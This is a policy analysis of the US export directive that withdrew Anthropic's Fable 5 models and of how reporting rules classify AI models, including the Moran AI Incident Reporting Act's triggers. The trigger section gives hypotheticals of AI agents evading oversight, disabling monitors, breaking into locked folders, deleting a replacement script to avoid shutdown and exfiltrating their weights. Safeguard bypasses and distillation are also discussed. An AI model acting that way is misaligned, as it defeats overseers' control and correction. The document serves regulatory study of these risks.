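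Giving a foreign person access inside the United States is a deemed export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. If that exchange is not a release, the deemed-export rule gave the department no authority to cut off foreign nationals in the United States.

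The government's best reply would probably be that a rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters, by analogy, that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

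The analogy helps Anthropic but is not decisive. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models by querying them systematically, a practice known as distillation, so the government could say the danger already exists. But distillation would justify a limit on bulk querying more easily than a ban on a single question from a programmer in Canada.

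Congress was already considering a change to the law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in offshore data centres. The Senate had a companion bill, and the legislation was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about the Anthropic dispute.

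Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence for this, especially alongside the advisory opinions, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they record how BIS read its own rules.

### A worldwide order under a country-specific provision

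Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* similarly argues that the department has often sent is-informed letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

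The department has not publicly explained the mismatch. It may have used section 744.22 to issue a letter with immediate effect, and relied on ECRA's power over emerging technologies for the order's breadth. If so, the order depends mainly on the interim-controls provision, and the government would have to show that Fable was an emerging technology essential to national security.

There is also a practical argument for a broad letter, since a spy can pose as a customer from a friendly country and Anthropic could not check. But Anthropic would have had the same problem under a letter covering only nationals of the listed countries, and might have had to switch off the models anyway.

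Other legal routes also had problems. Harvard Law Review considers the Treasury's sanctions power, which does cover services. The government has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But that power comes from a different statute, which exempts "informational materials" and so might protect a model's answers. The export regulations contain a comparable exception for widely disseminated software, which the article regards as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The argument seems stronger for Fable's published answers than for Fable itself, because the public could use the model but never obtained a copy.

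Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Anthropic was not a party. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the shutdown had cut off Legion's developers in Canada and that the company asked the court to set the directive aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the directive went beyond what ECRA and other laws allow.

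Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was also worried about the precedent. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes him asking what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government withdrew the directive. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether a model is technology or whether access to it is an export.

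### The dispute over the finding

Most of what is known about the government's reasons is second-hand. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said that bypassing the safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official made a similar claim to Axios, saying the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

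Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a press report of a different motive, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. He cautions that this came from a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. If the report was right, the government was reacting to suspected access by an adversary, which is much more serious than a weakness found by a friendly tester.

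Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used. In its statement of 12 June|Anthropic the company said that it had received only verbal evidence. It also said testers had found no universal bypass in Fable, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. It argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in statute.

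At the end of June, Anthropic named Amazon, one of its main investors and suppliers of computing power, as the source of the report. Anthropic had tested several other models, including weaker models of its own and models from competitors, and said they could reproduce the results. It nevertheless trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

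These tests are the most specific public evidence about the finding, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome. It reported that government researchers had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, though this is again the company's account of someone else's opinion. Hoefer notes some outside support from a group of cybersecurity experts, who urged the government to reverse its position, and from a researcher who had seen the underlying work and disputed that it was a bypass at all. The government published no evidence that would let anyone check its more alarming description.

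Politics made the motive harder to judge. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration did ask OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure, but it faced an order with penalties rather than a request.

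The factual dispute reflected a disagreement about what should justify a restriction. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, based on whether a model gives an adversary something not available elsewhere, from a capability-based approach, under which a sensitive ability is sufficient. Anthropic made the incremental argument that restricting Fable denied little to an attacker if several other models could do the same thing.

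A capability-based regulator would reply that no one can take back an ability once it has spread, and that waiting for proof of novelty may mean acting too late. The capability-based approach is also easier to administer, because officials need not track every competing model. But it would cover far more models, since nearly all advanced ones have some sensitive ability. Both positions are coherent, but the government did not say publicly which it had adopted, and a developer could not have worked it out from the regulations.

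### A trigger with no published threshold

The episode matters for incident reporting mainly because a single outside finding led to a worldwide shutdown within days of a model's release. No published rule required Amazon to report the finding or set how serious a finding had to be before officials restricted a model. The finding was at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions, since Anthropic knew of no harm resulting from any bypass. Hoefer points out that government evaluators could already test advanced models, but they lacked a published standard connecting test results to consequences.

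Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could discover or obtain it.

The Amazon finding's score would depend heavily on who assessed it. On Anthropic's account, it would score low on the first two criteria, because other models could do the same and the bypass was narrow. On Sacks's account, a finding that made a cyber weapon operable would presumably score high on the first criterion. A common scale would at least have required the two sides to state which measurement they disputed, though it would not have settled who should make that measurement.

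The prospect of a recall discourages disclosure, like the fines that Wei and Heim discuss, and it also gives a company less reason to look for weaknesses. A reporting rule could reduce the problem by setting a low threshold for telling the government about a finding and a much higher one for restricting the model. In June 2026 neither threshold was public.

Some of the replacements remain voluntary or secret. Anthropic promised to notify the government of "significant" bypasses and patterns of misuse, but did not define the word. An executive order of 2 June had already directed agencies to develop a classified process for identifying the models to which a voluntary federal review would apply, and a developer that has not seen the criteria cannot tell whether its model meets them. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the White House finalised the review framework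 in August but did not plan to publish it, and the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

Lau and colleagues describe a discussion draft in Congress that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. This requirement would be outside export law. The Cloud Security Act, another bill introduced in June, would stay closer to export controls. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. It targets foreign adversaries who rent chips they cannot buy, so it would not cover a weakness in a model's safeguards.

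The law firm Mayer Brown has made the clearest suggestion for a published export entry, though it is not an official proposal. The firm argues that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, BIS could place the models in a temporary 0Y521 entry, so that every developer would know which thresholds worry the government. BIS would still have to choose the parameters. The training threshold in 4E091 is one candidate, but it would not have separated Fable from Mythos, since the two share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

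## Why a model without a fixed function is hard to classify

The Commerce Department treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently for reasons that their shared weights do not explain. Anyone writing a reporting rule faces the same problem when defining which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly classified AI systems by their purpose, the amount of computation used to train them, or their capabilities.

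### Purpose

Britain screens company takeovers for national security risks, and a buyer must notify the government before acquiring a business active in any of 17 sensitive areas. Under the UK government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), a company falls into the AI area if it researches AI, or develops or produces anything that uses AI, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)* explains that the government narrowed an earlier definition to these higher-risk applications in July 2021.

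The test suits AI built for one job, but it doesn't help officials tell a dangerous general-purpose model from a harmless one. It covers a company whose software follows vehicles in drone footage and leaves out one whose software predicts crop yields. But a general-purpose model can pick out a face in a photograph, write control code for a robot arm and search a server for flaws. If "purpose" means anything a customer might do with the product, the test covers every developer of such a model. If it means the developer's own aim, the test never covers a company that set out to build a general assistant.

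The regulations define AI as technology that works towards "a specific objective", but a general-purpose model gets its objective from its user. They also define cyber security as the activities needed to protect networks and their users. Read literally, this definition covers a company whose AI defends networks but not one whose AI only breaks into them, unless that company falls under another sensitive area, such as defence.

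The government now intends to drop the three purposes. The draft in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2025) would instead cover companies that develop or modify products using an AI system, if the system is unavailable to consumers or if the aim is to create a system, change its capabilities or make it faster. It would also cover companies that test AI for safety, security or dangerous abilities. Some respondents found this too broad and asked for a computing threshold or an exemption for minor technical changes. In the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), ministers agreed to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude the use of licensed third-party systems. According to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*, a law firm's note from 2026, the government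 had not yet put the new regulations before Parliament, so the 2021 purposes still applied.

The draft would reliably cover developers of general-purpose models, but it sets no minimum level of capability, so a modest improvement to a translation tool could count. That breadth is manageable in a takeover regime because officials closely review only a small share of deals. Mondaq reports 1,324 notifications in 2025/26, and officials have typically called in about 55 deals a year, or roughly one for every 24 notifications. Each deal also happens only once and can wait for a decision. An incident rule applies to a covered model for as long as anyone runs it, so needlessly broad coverage would keep producing reports.

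American rules on investment in Chinese technology companies use an AI's purpose as one test. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they prohibit certain investments in a company that develops AI exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends its AI for such use. A general-purpose model has no exclusive use, so an American investor has to find out what the Chinese company intends. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Restrictions on Outbound Investments Under Proposed Regulations* describes an alternative test in the original proposal, under which an investor would also have had to notify the government if training had used a specified amount of computing power. That test can cover a general-purpose model whose developer does not admit to a military purpose.

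The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would replace these rules, and the department is taking comments until 7 December. The Treasury says it received about 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI investments in the programme's first 21 months.

### Training computation

Two thresholds for training compute are in common use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶, and the laws of California and New York use the same figure. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, by the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, so the model would be above the European threshold but below the American one.

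Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the computing threshold as "a proxy for a model's capabilities". The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. BIS relied on this when it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months. Under the proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without such a convention, two companies could report totals that differed by a factor of two for identical training.

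The same proposal covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days, so the government would have known who could train a covered model as well as who planned to.

The computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance keeps falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that it halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a level that took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, and less than the European limit eight months after that. BIS believed in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that its limit for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". As leading developers spend more on training, a fixed limit covers more of their ordinary products while missing efficient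 models of equal ability.

Regulators face a harder choice in updating a limit for AI models than officials did with the export limits on computers. Raising the limit as ordinary products approach it would exempt models as dangerous as those it once covered, while lowering it to account for efficiency gains would also cover many harmless ones.

The relation also varies by subject. Executive Order 14110 set a limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, one-thousandth of the general limit, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey. A specialised model can presumably reach a worrying level of biological skill without first learning unrelated skills.

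Training after the main run weakens the measure further. Developers refine a model through fine-tuning, which is training on selected examples, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. California counts this later training towards its limit. The BIS proposal defined training to include fine-tuning, but its reporting duty applied to "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations. A company that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in one run and 5 × 10²⁵ in another could have argued that neither run was reportable, although the finished model had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total.

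None of these limits counts the computation a model uses while answering, or the software tools a customer connects to it. The limits can also miss distilled models, because distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities with much less computation.

Attaching the duty to the developer rather than to each model would partly solve this problem. Once a company had trained one model above the limit, a rule could cover everything it trained, including small distilled versions. The British and American investment rules already classify companies by their activities, and California adds a revenue test for its stricter duties. Officials would avoid many arguments about individual models from the largest companies. The rule would still miss a small team with an efficient method, or a company that fine-tunes someone else's published model for cyberattacks.

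### Capability

Executive Order 14110 tried to define dangerous ability directly. A "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, contain at least tens of billions of weights, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

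- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The BIS proposal copied this definition but based the duty to notify only on computation. The definition mattered for the questions BIS would send after a notification, about training plans, protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour). A company would have had 30 days to answer. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would have met the definition without triggering a notification.

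The proposal never became a rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, listed it as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

The definition is still worth copying in two respects. It included models whose developers had added safeguards against the dangerous uses, and models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore have received the same classification. Its weakness is that "substantially", "powerful", "easily" and "serious" have no measurements attached, so a company could report almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how cautious it was. The minimum size would also exclude a small distilled model, however dangerous.

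Developers have since written more specific levels for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves its Critical cyber level for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

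Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training with known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help more expert groups with new weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. A rule that applies only at CB-2 would treat that model the same as one with no knowledge of biology.

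A legislator could refer to these levels, since the companies already run the tests. But the levels differ between companies, and each company writes, applies and can revise its own, so it could reduce its legal duties by changing its policy or testing less thoroughly. An official definition based on the same kinds of task would prevent companies from changing their duties by changing their policies, but it would still depend on the quality of the tests.

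### What the tests can measure

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version with further training completed it in 6 of 10. A model is unlikely to finish 32 linked steps by luck, so these results are strong evidence of ability, though weaker evidence that the model could attack a real company's network, because the simulation had no defenders responding to the intruder.

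The improvement may be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least that large would still appear in more than a third of such comparisons. A legal limit of "completes the range in half of attempts" would have covered only the later checkpoint, because it succeeded three more times.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in the success rate per step. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attempt. A completion rate of 30% then implies about 96.3% success per step, and a rate of 60% implies about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks.

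The number of attempts matters as well. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The 97% figure is closer to the real danger when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but the 30% figure is the better measure when the first failure sets off an alarm. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and the kind of target.

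Biological ability is harder to test because the dangerous part happens in a laboratory. In a randomised trial with AI models from mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Of the 77 with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the whole set, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. One more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference.

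The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter to a government. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate about seven times in ten. Because it tested novices, it provides little evidence about how much the models would help a trained team. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

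A failed capability test is generally weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may have refused, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. The order's third example, evading oversight through deception, is especially hard to test for, because a model with that ability might also hide it from testers. Capability tests are therefore more dependable for adding a model to a rule's coverage than for exempting one.

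### One set of weights under several configurations

A developer deploys a model's weights with instructions, filters and tools, and decides who gets access and how long the model may work on a task. Together these make up a configuration. The table shows that a computing limit reflects little of it.

| Configuration of the same model | Training computation | What a tester would probably find |
|---|---|---|
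| Public product with strict filters | Unchanged | Refusals of most dangerous requests, unless the tester finds a bypass |
| Version for vetted partners | Unchanged | More of the model's underlying ability |
| Agent with coding tools and hours to work | Unchanged | Completed attacks that a simple chatbot could only describe |
| Fine-tuned copy | Usually a little higher | Fewer refusals, or new specialist skills |
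| Published weights | Unchanged | Whatever the most skilled user can get out of the model |

The first two rows correspond to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra has a similar split. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI gives a small group of testers fuller access. A test of the public version mostly measures its filters, while a test with the filters off measures what someone could do with the model if they stole it or bypassed the filters. Both results are useful to a government, but a rule that requires "the model's" score doesn't specify which one, so the developer can choose.

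Tools can change the result as much as safeguards do. A model restricted to a chat window can explain how an intruder moves from one computer to the next. With a command line and network access, the same model can try the moves, read the error messages and correct itself. Customers often add these tools themselves, so the developer may never have tested the combination of model and tools that causes an incident.

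Fine-tuning can also make it unclear who the developer is. Brief training on a few examples can remove many refusals, and longer training can add skill in a narrow field. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵, far more than removing refusals requires. Removing refusals, the change that matters most for security, can therefore leave the original developer as the only party with duties, even if it doesn't know the modified copy exists.

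Publishing the weights makes this problem permanent, because the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copies. A capability test for an open model should therefore assume from the start that users will fine-tune it and give it good tools. The developer can still report what it finds before release and what outsiders tell it afterwards. But it cannot be expected to detect misuse on other people's computers, so covering an open model will produce fewer reports than covering an equally capable closed one.

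### When attackers and defenders want the same output

Even when a configuration is fully specified, its output can be useful or dangerous depending on who receives it. As in the dispute over intrusion software, an exploit that a model writes for a file-transfer program can help the program's maintainer test a patch or help an intruder attack a hospital. The "specially designed" test in export law cannot separate the two cases, because the model has no design history tied to either use.

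Asking a model only to repair a flaw does not remove the danger, because once the maintainer publishes the corrected version, anyone can compare it with the old one. That comparison often reveals the flaw, and users who have not installed the update remain exposed. The danger therefore depends partly on how quickly people update their software, which no test of the model can measure.

The order's definition has the same difficulty, since defenders also want to find flaws automatically in a wide range of software. BIS noted in the Federal Register that makers of cybersecurity software use AI to detect and respond to attacks faster. It wanted dangerous models to be reported to the government but also available to the American defence industry. A model can deserve close attention because it is the best tool available for repairing software, so coverage under a reporting rule should not imply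 that the model is harmful or that its developer has done something wrong.

### Uplift, retesting and classification by configuration

A rule that measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it, would reduce some of these problems. Anthropic defended Fable 5 on this basis, arguing that other models could reproduce the reported results. Such a rule would not penalise a model for repeating what is in a library book, and it would require testers to compare the model with a definite baseline.

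Classifying such a model by the capability it adds is difficult because the result depends on the baseline. Suppose 5% of novices can do a dangerous task with the internet alone, and a rule covers any model that adds at least five percentage points to what people can already do, including with earlier models. If four successive models each add four points, none meets the threshold, yet the success rate rises to 21%. A baseline that excludes all AI models would prevent this drift, though the rule would eventually cover nearly every advanced model. For reporting, covering too many models seems better than covering too few, because coverage requires some paperwork from a company and does not take its product off the market. The biology trial also shows how slow and imprecise uplift studies can be, so they are better suited to checking thresholds occasionally than to classifying each new model.

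To keep test results current, a rule could name the changes that require a new test: substantial further training, new tools that let the model act on other systems, removal of a major safeguard, and publication of the weights. It would also need a regular retest, because testers get better at drawing out abilities that a model already had. Export law requires a manufacturer who redesigns a valve to classify it again, but a valve's design may last for years. Retesting a model after every change would be harder, because its developer can adjust filters and instructions every week and customers can add tools every day. British respondents raised a similar objection when they asked the UK government to exclude minor alterations, and ministers agreed to exempt some routine changes.

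Classifying models by their configuration rather than their weights would explain why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might deserve different treatment. This approach makes sense for licensing, because a licence can allow everyone to use the filtered version and only vetted customers to use the other. But it has a serious flaw for incident reporting. If strong safeguards exempted a model from the rule, the developer's duty to report would begin only when someone bypassed them, which is when the developer would have something embarrassing to report. The 2024 definition avoided this problem by ignoring safeguards.

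Whether a rule should classify a model by its weights or by its deployed configuration depends on the threat. For theft, the rule should be based on what the model can do without its filters. The same applies to an agent that escapes control inside its developer's network, where staff may be running it with few restrictions. For misuse by customers, the configuration matters more, because it determines what they could reach and what the developer could see. A rule could base coverage on what the weights can do at their most capable, and require the report to describe the configuration, including the safeguards, tools and access in place at the time.

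## Listing reportable events one by one

A reporting rule has to specify which events the developers of covered models must report. The White House's October 2026 instruction did not specify them, and Hoefer describes the planned reporting process as one for breaches, hacks and "other incidents", which could mean almost anything. Lawmakers could instead list the events in advance, as the drafters of export controls do, and let developers check each event against the list. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, takes this approach.

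### Coverage and status of the Moran bill

The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce, within 180 days of enactment, to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and to designate those that meet them. The word "other" would allow a threshold based on computing power.

When setting the thresholds, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model can do the things on the bill's list of reportable activity. The criteria for covering a model therefore overlap with the triggers for reporting. If Commerce designates a model because it can attack computer networks, the developer must then report that capability, which the department already knows about.

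The duty also falls on anyone who substantially modifies a covered model so that, in the Secretary's judgement, it meets a threshold. This could include a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for cyberattacks. The European test, which is based on a third of the training computation, would usually miss such a company. But because the clause refers to modifying a model that is already covered, a company that made a harmless open model dangerous could argue that it had not modified a covered model, at least until Commerce designated the result.

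Moran introduced the bill as H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in August. In late August, the legislation tracker used for PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act* listed no votes on the bill.

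The same committee has a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes this broader bill, which would also require incident reports and whose Republican author hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a press report that its Democratic co-author was rewriting it to expand those reports. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so Moran will have to reintroduce his in January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will then control the House, and Moran has some allies among them, since he co-chairs a new caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, Whitesides and Don Beyer.

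### The seven triggers

A covered developer would have seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that any of the following has occurred:

- **(A)** the model behaves as if it is trying to evade oversight, deceive its testers or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- **(B)** someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, steals them or makes a credible attempt to, or the model itself tries to copy them out;
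- **(C)** the model has capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- **(D)** the model shows, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research;
- **(E)** the model has capabilities that could materially help people get or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them;
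- **(F)** harm of one of these kinds was reasonably likely, and only luck or an outsider prevented it;
- **(G)** anything else related to serious harm that Commerce adds by rulemaking.

Trigger (A) sets no minimum severity. A coding agent that finds a folder locked and looks for another way in has tried to gain unauthorised access. On a strict reading, its developer would have to report this, just as it would have to report an agent switching off its own monitoring.

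The trigger also depends on words that imply intent, such as "deceive" and "resist". Eurasia Review argues that an incident record should separate what an agent did from theories about what it intended, because an agent's fluent account of its own conduct cannot replace tool logs and network records. A trigger worded as "the agent disabled a monitor" would be easier to check against those records than one worded as "the agent tried to evade oversight".

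The bill exempts behaviour that developers provoke on purpose from (A), but only if the behaviour arose solely in an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour is "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". Suppose a tester tells a model that a script will replace it at noon and leaves the script within its reach, and the model deletes the script. The first two conditions clearly hold. But the developer ran the test to learn how the model might behave in deployment, and the developer can leave the deletion unreported only by deciding that the test was a poor indication of that.

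Some exception is necessary, because a duty to report every misdeed that a test was designed to elicit would flood the department with reports and discourage testing. But this exception gives companies a reason to dismiss unwelcome results as artefacts of the test. It would not cover an agent that broke out of an exercise meant to measure hacking skill, because that test was not designed to elicit an escape. It also does not apply to the other triggers, so a cyber capability that appears only in a test is still reportable under (C).

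Trigger (B) has no severity test either, but theft of a covered model's weights is serious enough not to need one. An attempted theft counts only if the developer reasonably thinks it had a credible prospect of success, which rules out routine phishing emails. The clause on models that copy themselves is less clear, because it refers to a model trying to exfiltrate its weights, or otherwise help transfer them, "outside of a testing environment". That phrase could describe where the weights would go or where the model is when it tries. On the second reading, a model under test that tried to send its weights to a stranger's server would not trigger a report under (B).

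The word "unprompted" weakens trigger (D). Moran's press release, in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, refers instead to evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful systems. If a company tells an agent to improve its next model and leaves it alone for a week, the agent works autonomously but not unprompted. The bill's wording seems to exclude this case, although companies would most likely automate their research this way.

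Trigger (F) is the bill's provision for near misses. It covers only harm averted for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, a developer may have to report that its model gave correct instructions for a nerve agent to a novelist, because harm was averted by the novelist's lack of intent to make one. If three safeguards had failed and a fourth had blocked the answer, (F) would not apply. This limit excludes millions of routine refusals, but it also excludes cases that show how close the safeguards came to failing. Requiring developers to report when only the last safeguard held would capture many of those cases.

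The list also has no separate trigger for an attack that someone carries out with the model. The developer would have to treat the attack as evidence of a capability under (C) or (E). If it had already reported that capability, it could argue that a later attack revealed nothing new. Read literally, the bill covers an attack that failed by luck more directly than one that succeeded. Moran probably did not intend this, and adding a short trigger for serious misuse would fix it.

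### Adjectives in place of parameters

Each trigger has some of the parts of a control-list entry. For example, (B) names an item (the weights), (A) has an exclusion note, and the phrases about national security in (C) and (E) serve as reasons for control. But the triggers lack a measurable parameter. A valve maker can measure whether its product reaches 5 mm, but a developer applying (C) must decide whether the help is material, the software is important and the risk is serious.

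A model might find flaws in a popular file-transfer program in one hour, when a skilled tester would need eight. One company's lawyers could call that speedup material, while another's could argue that it isn't, because the tester would have found the same flaws by the evening. Both readings are reasonable, so two companies with the same test result could act differently without either breaking the law.

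Unlike trigger (C), trigger (E) at least includes a baseline, since it refers to people who would not otherwise have the capability. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could reproduce the reported results. That defence would therefore carry more weight in response to a weapons finding than to the cyber finding it addressed.

Imprecise terms such as "serious" and "material" do not need amending when the technology improves, whereas officials had to raise the export limit on computers at least seven times in nine years. A developer also cannot tune a model to fall just short of an imprecise threshold. But the bill allows penalties of up to $2 million a day, so a cautious company would probably report anything that might meet the description.

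Commerce could fill the gap. The bill lets it write whatever regulations it needs and directs it to minimise unnecessary ambiguity. However, the Secretary has to set thresholds only for the models. For the triggers, the bill requires only compliance guidelines, which Commerce could issue without defining any of the adjectives.

Trigger (G), like a catch-all control, is meant to cover whatever the list omits, but it works more slowly. An exporter's catch-all duty can apply to an item that officials have never considered, whereas nobody has to report a new kind of event under (G) until Commerce finishes a rulemaking. Trigger (G) is closer to the temporary 0Y521 entries in export law, where officials must also describe the new item before anyone has a duty. Waiting for a rule is fairer to developers, who do not have to guess what the government might want. However, the first event of a new kind,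 probably the one officials would most want to hear about, may go unreported.

### Events and discoveries

Triggers (C), (D) and (E) concern what a model can do, so they cover discoveries rather than events. Unlike a theft, which happens on a particular day whether or not the company is looking, a capability may have existed for months before a tester concludes from the evidence that the model has it.

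The difference makes the bill's seven-day deadline unclear, because the seven days begin when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". Suppose a tester sees a model complete one attack on Monday and repeats the result on Thursday, and a safety committee accepts the finding two weeks later. The company could plausibly count from any of these dates. The bill also doesn't specify whether a developer must file again when its next model has the same capability.

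Governments also use the two kinds of report differently. After a theft or break-in, officials help contain the damage and warn the victims, whereas a report of a discovery mainly gives them time to prepare, since there may be no damage to contain. In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a separate system of capability reports for this purpose, loosely modelled on how security researchers disclose software flaws to the people who can fix them.

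A capability report would begin with a finder, who might work for the developer or be an independent researcher. The finder would send the evidence to a coordinator, a government clearing house that would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders. The defenders, mainly agencies responsible for countering a particular danger such as attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons, would analyse the report and organise a response. Each would belong to a working group with a lead agency, so that a report on biology would not end up with cyber specialists.

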